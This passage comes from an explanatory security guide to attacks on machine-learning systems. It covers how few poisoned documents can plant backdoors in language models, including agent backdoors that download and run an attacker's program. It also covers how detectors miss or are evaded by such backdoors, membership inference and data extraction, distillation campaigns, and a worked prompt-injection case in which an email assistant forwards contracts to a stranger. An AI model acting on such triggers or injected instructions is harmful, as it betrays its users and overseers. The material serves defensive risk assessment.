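In the experiment, poisoning the largest model took 250 documents, the same number as the smallest. An assessor who assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed 0.1% of the training data will wrongly conclude that the largest model is some 22 times harder to poison. A larger training set may even help the attacker, since it offers more places to plant poisoned documents.

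The pattern also held when the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mainly determined the attack's success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The study has limits that people often overlook when they cite its headline number. It tested a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is a nuisance and easy to teach. The largest model was small compared with commercial systems. The team did not give its pretrained models the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

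In its own account of the work, Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set at all. Anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a comment planted on a web page ends up in the training data. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000 attempts, which the paper describes as within reach of automated commenting. The assessor therefore needs to know how many documents the attack requires and how likely each is to end up in the training data.

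Percentages remain the right measure for availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A fixed number of bad documents in a growing collection does less and less general damage, because ε shrinks.

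### More harmful behaviour

Two follow-ups from 2026 planted backdoors that trigger actions instead of gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, it survived all the later training. When the trigger was an ordinary string in the user's own request, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in the material the agent reads.

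With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%, based on a single training run. Those documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to quote "250 documents" as the number needed for a dangerous backdoor. Larger models were more susceptible in this study, but all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the result can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

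*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier result, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. Nobody has yet published a way to predict the number needed for a new behaviour.

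### Why testing misses a backdoor

A tester looking for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Even if she knew that it was exactly three tokens long, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 125 trillion possible triggers, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. In practice she doesn't know the length, or even whether the trigger is a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of strings scattered over a conversation, and other work in which it was the act of fine-tuning the model. In the second case, a company could test a downloaded model thoroughly and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own use.

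Without its trigger, a well-made backdoor has no noticeable effect on a model's behavior. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks.

The reviews that the shop holds back to check each new ranker also carry votes from the same shoppers. If the agency's accounts voted on those reviews too, a ranker that has learned to favour the agency will look more accurate.

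### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) asks whether better tests could ever solve the problem of backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it.

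Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves like the original unless some digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. Someone who can only query the two models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. This works for any classifier if the signature scheme is secure, but the proof doesn't cover the case where the bank inspects the weights.

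The second construction does cover it. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the data and those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most cryptographers believe. They left open whether the method extends to other training algorithms, so the proofs don't cover today's language models.

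In both constructions the attacker trains the model. An attacker who only plants web pages has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. For the backdoor to work, the training program must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same program. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the argument.

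This helps mostly after an attack is discovered, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an assessor doesn't have before release. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What detectors achieve

These theorems don't rule out detecting ordinary backdoors, and several methods can detect them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a token of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, in 14 out of 14 backdoors. When an attacker who knew the method changed which parts of the model the poisoned training could alter, the score fell to 0 out of 16, and the backdoor was no less effective in the runs where this was checked.

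How well other methods work depends on the kind of trigger the attacker chose. One published scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely, on the theory that it will repeat some of the poisoned training data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to it. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about older defences, most of which were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

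Scanners also raise false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label barely helps distinguish tampered models from clean ones. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-on files for image generators, caught 96.55% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones.

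If one add-on in a thousand has a backdoor, a company that scans 10,000 will flag about 10 bad files and 1,094 good ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26,000. These figures assume that attackers haven't adapted to the scanner, and Khilar's second result shows how much that assumption matters.

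### Provenance records

Since tests of the finished model are weak evidence, an assessor also asks who had the opportunity to corrupt it. *Provenance* records list where each dataset and set of weights came from, who changed it, and when. They usually include a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommend using these records together with access controls.

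Suppose the email assistant's maker downloaded an open model and fine-tuned it on 3,000 sample replies from a contractor. The records show that the weights match the publisher's hash and that two named employees approved the replies. The assessor can rule out tampering with the download and estimate separately how far to trust the publisher, the contractor and the employees. Without the records, she would have to consider anyone who had handled the files.

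A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. If the publisher planted a backdoor before then, the hash will still match. An accurate record of the training data also does not show whether someone edited the weights after training, which is why *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes such edits as a risk beyond conventional provenance checks.

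Provenance records are weakest for web data. A developer can list the address of every page it collected but can't establish that the authors are trustworthy, and even a reputable site may include comments from anyone. If the dataset is a list of links, a page can also change after the list is compiled and before the developer downloads it. The developer can detect such changes if the list includes a hash of each page.

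Complete records are still useful after something goes wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, which traces a known misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible, but this is possible only if the developer kept the data. For outsourced training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the provider could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program, using random numbers it didn't choose. Producing this proof takes the provider considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who is paying for the provider's expertise and so can't specify the program.

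### Malicious code in a model file

"Malicious model" can also mean a model file in which an attacker has hidden ordinary malware. Some file formats for storing models can hold code as well as numbers, and that code runs when someone loads the file. The malware runs with that person's permissions and does its damage before the model receives any input, and the model itself may work perfectly.

| | Poisoned model | Model file with malicious code |
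|---|---|---|
| Where the attack is | In the values of the weights | In instructions stored beside the weights |
| When it acts | When the model processes certain inputs | When someone loads the file |
| What it can reach | Whatever the model's output affects | Whatever the loading program can access |
| Useful defences | Provenance, backdoor detection, limits on what the model may do | Malware scanning, isolation, formats that store only numbers |

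Vassilev and colleagues classify both hidden code in model files and backdoors in model weights as supply-chain model poisoning, so an assessor who reads that a supplier "checks its models for poisoning" should ask which kind the supplier checks for. A malware scanner won't detect poisoned weights, and switching to a format that stores only numbers removes the hidden code but leaves the backdoor.

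Agents combine the two problems. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted consists only of weights, but when the agent meets the trigger, it downloads and runs the attacker's program. The attacker can change that program at any time without touching the model again, so the backdoor's behavior may have changed since it was last analyzed. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the agent's actions that don't require knowing the trigger, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones.

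## Attacks that steal or exhaust: training data, models and computing resources

An attacker can profit even from a model that has no backdoor and works exactly as its developer intended. The model's answers carry information about its training data and weights, and every answer costs somebody money to compute.

### Membership inference as a game

*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the training data has learned the diagnosis. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attacker's success through a game:

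1. The tester draws a training set and trains a model on it.
2. The tester tosses a coin. On heads she picks a record from the training set, and on tails she draws a fresh one from the same source.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label. He can query the model and draw more records from the source.
4. He answers "member" or "non-member".

The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members.

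The simplest attack relies on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on its training records. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the loss on it is below some threshold. Carlini and colleagues found that this was right about 60% of the time against a CIFAR-10 image classifier, where random guessing would score 50%. But on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Most of its success came from recognising images that were not in the training data, which rarely harms anyone.

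Conversely, an attack whose average accuracy is close to chance can still expose a few people. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone.

For this reason Carlini and colleagues report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own *likelihood-ratio attack* starts by training many *shadow models* on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without. The attacker notes how confident each shadow model is about the record, fits one bell curve to each half, and computes

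Λ = p(observed confidence | record in) / p(observed confidence | record out)

using the real model's confidence. A large Λ suggests a member. The two curves belong to that one record, so the attack does not mistake an easy picture for a familiar one. Compared with the simple threshold, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 59.4% to 63.8%, but it raised the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives from 0.0% to 8.4%.

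To see the practical difference, suppose a clinic trains a model on 1,000 patients from a town of 100,000, and an attacker tests whether each resident's data was used in training. The last two rows use the CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Patients named | Others named | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time about everyone | 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
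| Likelihood ratio | 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| Likelihood ratio, stricter threshold | 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

An assessor can run these attacks before release, and she has an advantage over an outsider because she knows which records are in the training set. She also needs many records that are not in it. With only 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about one false positive, too few to measure the rate reliably. Limiting queries after release does little, because the attacker needs only a few queries per record and does most of the computation on his own shadow models. Hiding the confidence scores helps more, although Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use only the predicted label.

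### Membership inference on language models

The likelihood-ratio attack is still a standard reference point. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) treats it as the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes six minutes to train, but a large language model takes months. Because training shadow models of that size takes so long, most researchers had used weaker attacks on language models, which often did little better than guessing.

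Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the strong version of the attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. Their main measure was the *area under the curve*, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. For models that saw each document once, as is common in large training runs, the area under the curve ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. It reached 0.797 when a 140-million-parameter model made ten passes over its data.

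Carlini and colleagues had warned against using area under the curve because more than half of it comes from false-positive rates above 50%. Hayes and colleagues chose it because it is easier to display, but they also plotted true-positive rates at fixed false-positive rates. Because area under the curve is an average, a score below 0.7 doesn't show that every record is safe. Longer records and those the model saw late in training tended to be more exposed.

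Some earlier papers reported areas under the ROC curve of about 0.8 on large commercial-style models. Those tests used old documents as members and documents from after the training cut-off as non-members, so an attack could score well by telling old text from new.

Fine-tuning usually involves less data, so an assessor might expect it to leak more. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the area under the curve ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and attacks found between 0.8% and 5.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At these rates, the clinic's attacker would correctly name at most 53 patients and wrongly name 990 other people.

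### A bound that holds for every attack

Testing can show only how well the tester's own attacks work. *Differential privacy* limits all of them. A training procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible trained models,

P[ M(D) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · P[ M(D′) ∈ O ] + δ

Now let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let O be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The left-hand probability is then his true-positive rate and the right-hand one his false-positive rate, which gives

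true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. The clinic's attacker would expect to correctly name no more than 3 of the 1,000 patients while wrongly naming 99 other people, whatever method he used. With ε = 3 the limit is 2%. With ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit.

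Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far any one example can move the weights at each step and adding random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues note that many organisations settle for a large ε, and that the 2020 US census release used 19.61. The theoretical analysis behind such figures often overestimates leakage, so the real leakage may be much smaller than the bound allows.

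An assessor can check a claimed ε by using the formula to calculate the smallest ε consistent with an attack's results. If an attack reaches a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln(0.084 / 0.001), or about 4.4, and a supplier who claims ε = 1 has made a mistake. For stronger tests, auditors insert *canaries*, made-up records that are easy to recognise, into the training data and look for traces of them in the model. The assessor should also ask what counts as one record. If ε = 1 protects a single email and the office worker wrote three of the training emails, her protection as a person is closer to ε = 3.

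### Memorised text and data extraction

*Data extraction* recovers training records that the attacker doesn't already have, whereas membership inference confirms that a record he holds was in the training data. Extraction is possible because models memorise some of their training data, and developers can't simply switch this off. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that for some kinds of data, a model must memorise to be nearly as accurate as possible.

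*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes extraction as a stronger attack than membership inference, and researchers have often assumed that a record exposed to membership inference is also at risk of extraction. Hayes and colleagues tested this assumption on their 140-million-parameter model. Of the 1,000 records that their membership inference attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For the most exposed training record, that probability was about 1 in 100,000.

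The chance of extracting a record at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At that q, it takes about 230,000 tries to reach a 90% chance of success, and 1,000 tries give a 1% chance. The experiment covered one small model trained on its data once, so it doesn't show that large commercial models are equally hard to extract from. But the formula lets the assessor consider q and n separately. She can compute q before release for every record that worries her, while n depends on how many queries the service allows. An attacker must also recognise the right answer among his failed attempts, and a membership test helps him do that.

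Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two related attacks. In *model inversion*, the attacker reconstructs a typical example of a class, such as a generic face, instead of a particular training record. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer a sensitive field.

### Properties of the whole dataset

*Property inference* reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a certain characteristic. The victim may be an organisation rather than an individual. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin machines, which could reveal whether the machines' owners had patched two well-known processor flaws.

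Differential privacy hides the effect of one record, so it gives little protection to a property that thousands of records share. Vassilev and colleagues report disappointing results when researchers tried it. An attacker who can also poison the training data can make the property easier to infer. To test for the problem, an assessor trains models on datasets with different proportions of records that have the property, and measures how often an attacker can tell the models apart. The assessor has to decide beforehand which properties are secret, and may miss one that a rival cares about.

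### System prompts and other people's conversations

A generative system also handles confidential text that was never in its training data. Its developer's system prompt is in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. Testers can measure such leaks well because they can compare the output with the original prompt. An attacker who extracts the prompt once can publish it, so it is safer to assume that it will leak and to keep passwords and customer data out of it. A leaked prompt that contains no secrets mostly helps competitors and people looking for ways around the system's rules.

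Text that other users typed can leak in two ways. If the provider trains later models on conversations, those conversations become training data and everything above applies to them. Otherwise the leak usually comes from the surrounding software, for instance when it stores one customer's conversation where another customer's session can read it. The tester can plant a distinctive phrase in one account and search for it from another. (Data that a model leaks because of indirect prompt injection is a separate matter, since there the attacker's text gives the orders.)

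In 2026, OpenAI found a less obvious way for attackers to steal information from its reasoning models, which write private working notes before they answer. To avoid storing these notes, OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026) reports that someone who had obtained another user's encrypted notes could replay them and recover the contents, until OpenAI fixed the flaw.

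### Copying the weights

*Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Copying a simple model's parameters takes only school algebra. The three-pixel advertisement filter described earlier computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. If it returned that score, an attacker could send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and get back the weights 2, −3 and 1. If it returned only "block" or "allow", the attacker would need many more queries and would learn the weights only up to a common scale factor.

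This is harder with larger networks. Reordering a network's internal units gives a different list of weights that computes the same function, so queries alone can't show which list the developer has. Vassilev and colleagues report that even finding a network with identical outputs is computationally prohibitive in general. That is a worst-case result, and researchers have recovered the weights of some small networks. Others have used physical signals, such as electromagnetic emissions from the hardware, which query limits don't affect.

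### Imitating behaviour

Most commercial copying of models is done without taking the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" only for the systematic and unauthorised distillation of somebody else's model. The copy has different weights from the original and perhaps a different design. Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of copying, because it protects the training data and not the model.

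In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to train on the answers of its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, 2026). In September, OpenAI described a July campaign to extract its models' private notes, and Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed its own customers' requests to Claude for ten days.

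| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories (Anthropic, February) | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Private notes (OpenAI, September) | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |
| Relayed requests (Anthropic, September) | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

On these averages, a limit of 1,000 requests per account would have stopped none of the three campaigns. The first was detected because prompts across its accounts were repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that people also use the same querying methods for benign reasons, so a detector that catches copiers will sometimes flag honest researchers.

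These accounts come from the victims, and outsiders can check little of them. OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The evidence for the technique itself is stronger, because independent researchers demonstrated a similar attack on the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

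The US government has taken the companies' side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1, but they don't say so. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (2026) adds that the American developers have also been accused of using other people's data without permission.

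Before release, a developer can train a copy using a given number of queries and measure how good it becomes, and can test how often attackers extract the private notes. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports that in internal tests with adaptive attacks, the success rate for extracting notes from an earlier request fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For notes from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* (2026).

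If real attacks succeeded no more often than those in the tests, 16,000 requests at 0.2% would yield about 32 sets of notes instead of 8,640. A million requests would yield 2,000 sets, so the damage depends on how fast OpenAI finds and closes the accounts. The test also leaves out ordinary answers, which a copier can train on without extracting any notes. However, OpenAI found that exact notes were generally better training material for cybersecurity tasks than summaries, which suggests that hiding the notes reduces the harm.

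### Running up the bill

An attacker can also try to exhaust a system's computing resources. In a traditional *denial-of-service* attack, he sends so many requests that the service can't answer anyone else. With learned systems, a few requests that require a lot of computation may be enough. Vassilev and colleagues list *energy-latency* attacks on predictive models, which make a model use more power or time. Many classifiers do the same amount of arithmetic for every input and offer little to exploit, but some stop early on easy inputs, and an attacker can send inputs that prevent this.

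Generative systems are more exposed because their cost grows with the length of the text, and an agent reads its whole text again at each step. If the text starts at L tokens and grows by m tokens a step, then over k steps the agent reads

kL + m · k(k − 1)/2

tokens. Suppose the email assistant starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. A normal task of 5 steps reads 20,000 tokens. If a stranger's email sends the assistant on a pointless search of 50 steps, it reads 1,325,000, so ten times the steps cost 66 times as much. At £2 per million tokens, the bill rises from 4p to £2.65, and 10,000 such emails would cost £26,500. Providers can reuse earlier computation to make repeated text cheaper, which softens the growth.

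The security group OWASP calls this kind of problem "unbounded consumption", and the remedy is to set limits. Ordinary code can enforce a maximum number of tokens, steps and seconds, so an assessor can work out the worst case for a single request quite reliably. If the assistant stops after 10 steps, the hostile email can make it read at most 65,000 tokens, which cost 13p. The limit also cuts off legitimate tasks that need more than 10 steps.

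The total bill depends on how many requests arrive and who pays for them, and testing before release can't determine either. A monthly spending cap protects the assistant's maker from a very large bill, but once the attacker has used up the cap, the assistant stops working for every customer.

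## How published schemes classify the threats, and where they disagree

Suppose a stranger emails the office worker a hidden instruction to search her mailbox for contracts and forward them to him. Her AI assistant reads the email while summarising the morning's post and sends the contracts. This is an indirect prompt injection, but the published lists of AI threats use several names for it, and one list barely covers it. The lists differ mainly because their makers had different purposes. NIST wanted to give researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes how attacks unfold so that defenders can recognise them. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning wanted to help engineers find weak points while designing a system, and OWASP tells developers which weaknesses to deal with first.

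### Kinds of attack and steps of attack

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the type of system, the life-cycle stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The planted email is an attack on a generative system after deployment. The attacker wants private information, controls something that the model reads, and knows little or nothing about the model. This description covers every part of an attacker model except the attacker's budget.

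An assessor can also use the taxonomy to find attackers she has forgotten. For predictive systems, it separates attackers by whether they can control the training data, the model's weights, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, and whether they can send queries. None of the five attackers on the review ranker could alter the weights or the source code. Someone who tampers with a free software library used by the shop's training program is a sixth attacker, and an intruder who replaces the weights is a seventh. The intruder may get in with a stolen password, but the taxonomy doesn't cover the password theft, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity.

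MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, describes an attack from start to finish. Each *tactic* is something the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into the system, and each *technique* is a way of achieving it. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. The planted email involves at least five tactics. The names in the first column below come from ATLAS, and the assessor has to fill in the last column for her own system.

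| ATLAS tactic | What happens | Where the firm could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The stranger finds the worker's address and learns which assistant she uses | Hardly anywhere |
| Initial access | His email reaches her mailbox | The mail filter |
| Execution | The assistant follows the hidden instruction | A detector that checks incoming text |
| Collection | The assistant searches old mail for contracts | A rule that blocks old mail while the assistant is reading a stranger's message |
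| Exfiltration | The assistant sends the contracts out | The worker's approval of outgoing mail |

The firm needs to succeed at only one of these steps, which an assessor can't tell from a single label such as "privacy compromise".

ATLAS changes quickly, and MITRE now updates it monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). The latest release mentioned in CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* is dated 27 May 2026 and has 16 tactics. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 112 entries in September 2025, made up of 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and Vectra AI's figures for that November add up to 140. EC-Council gave 170 in August 2026, presumably counting both techniques and sub-techniques. If so, a firm that had tested its assistant against every entry in September 2025 had covered at most two-thirds of the catalogue eleven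 months later. Much of the growth comes from contributors documenting more attacks, so it does not mean that AI systems became more dangerous at the same rate.

The strength of the evidence also varies between entries. CyberDefenders says that published research or a documented incident supports every technique, but an attack that worked once in a university is very different from one that criminals use. MITRE therefore gives each technique a maturity level, such as "feasible" for one that has worked in a research or academic setting. An assessor can filter by level, but even a technique used against a real victim may be rare.

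### Parts of the system

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) starts from a diagram of a generic system rather than from an attacker. This Berryville analysis divides the system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. It lists 78 risks, most of them assigned to a single component.

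This approach can turn up problems that an assessor would miss by considering only attackers. One risk to raw data is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs later become its inputs. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google's translation system once learned from web pages it had translated itself. The review ranker has a loop too. Shoppers mostly read the first page, so the reviews there collect most of the "helpful" votes, which become next week's targets. The loop arises without an attacker, but a seller who gets a fake review onto the first page once may keep it there.

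McGraw and colleagues deliberately mix attacks with what they call intrinsic design flaws, because "no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure." Their ten most important risks include data poisoning, but also irreproducible results and models that memorise their training data.

The mixture makes the list harder to use for estimating risk. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, a review of the analysis, points out that some entries are things an attacker could do, some are things that could go wrong, and some are consequences, such as legal trouble. It also found some entries hard to tell apart, such as "data confidentiality" and "storage". An assessor who gave each entry its own likelihood and severity could count the same harm two or three times, for example as careless storage, tampered data and a lawsuit. The review concludes that the document is more useful as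 an analysis than as a tool for doing one.

The planted email belongs under inputs but fits badly there. The best-known risk to inputs is the adversarial example, which McGraw and colleagues describe as malicious input that causes a false prediction or categorisation, whereas the assistant's mistake was to send contracts to a stranger. The last component in the 2020 diagram is outputs, and there is no component for the tools that a model's output might operate.

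### Ranked weaknesses

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (August 2026) ranks ten weaknesses of applications built on large language models, all of which the email assistant could have.

| 2026 | 2025 | Weakness | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A stranger's email changes what the assistant does |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The assistant puts one client's bank details in a reply to another |
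| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can delete mail, although it only needs to read and reply |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The assistant's maker downloads a model that somebody has tampered with |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | A contractor plants a backdoor in the sample replies |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One email sets off a long and costly search |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant gives the wrong renewal date for a contract |
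| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | The assistant reveals its standing instructions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used for searching documents returns another customer's mail |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The mail program automatically loads a link written by the assistant, and the link carries private data out |

The planted email falls under the first three headings. Prompt injection is the cause, disclosure is the harm, and the assistant's power to search and send without approval is the condition that made the harm possible. An analyst who has to pick one heading must first decide whether to record the cause, the harm or the condition.

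OWASP also has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the first list is for a model that serves as a component of an application, and the second is for a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The email assistant fits both descriptions. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up of eight incidents from early 2026 classifies each one under both lists. One of the eight is a break-in at Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude as a tool. Many assessors would leave it out of a list of attacks on AI systems because it is an attack with AI.

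### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

In earlier editions, OWASP ranked weaknesses by practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, according to ReversingLabs, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Its classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus and because a single unusual year of incidents could otherwise distort it.

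Practitioners ranked prompt injection first. On incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. To see how the weights settle such a conflict, suppose that each source gives a weakness a score from 0 to 10:

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

If prompt injection scores 10 on the vote and 0 on incidents, its final score is 7.5. A weakness that scores 10 on incidents would need more than 6.7 on the vote to overtake it. If misinformation, which has many incidents but little support among voters, scores 2 on the vote and 9 on incidents, its final score is 3.75. With equal weights, prompt injection would get 5 and misinformation 5.5, reversing their order. These scores are invented, but they show that first place depends partly on the weights. OWASP's argument about noisy data is a good reason to give incidents less weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be one-quarter.

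### Is prompt injection overrated?

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). The obvious alternative explanation is that the danger is overrated.

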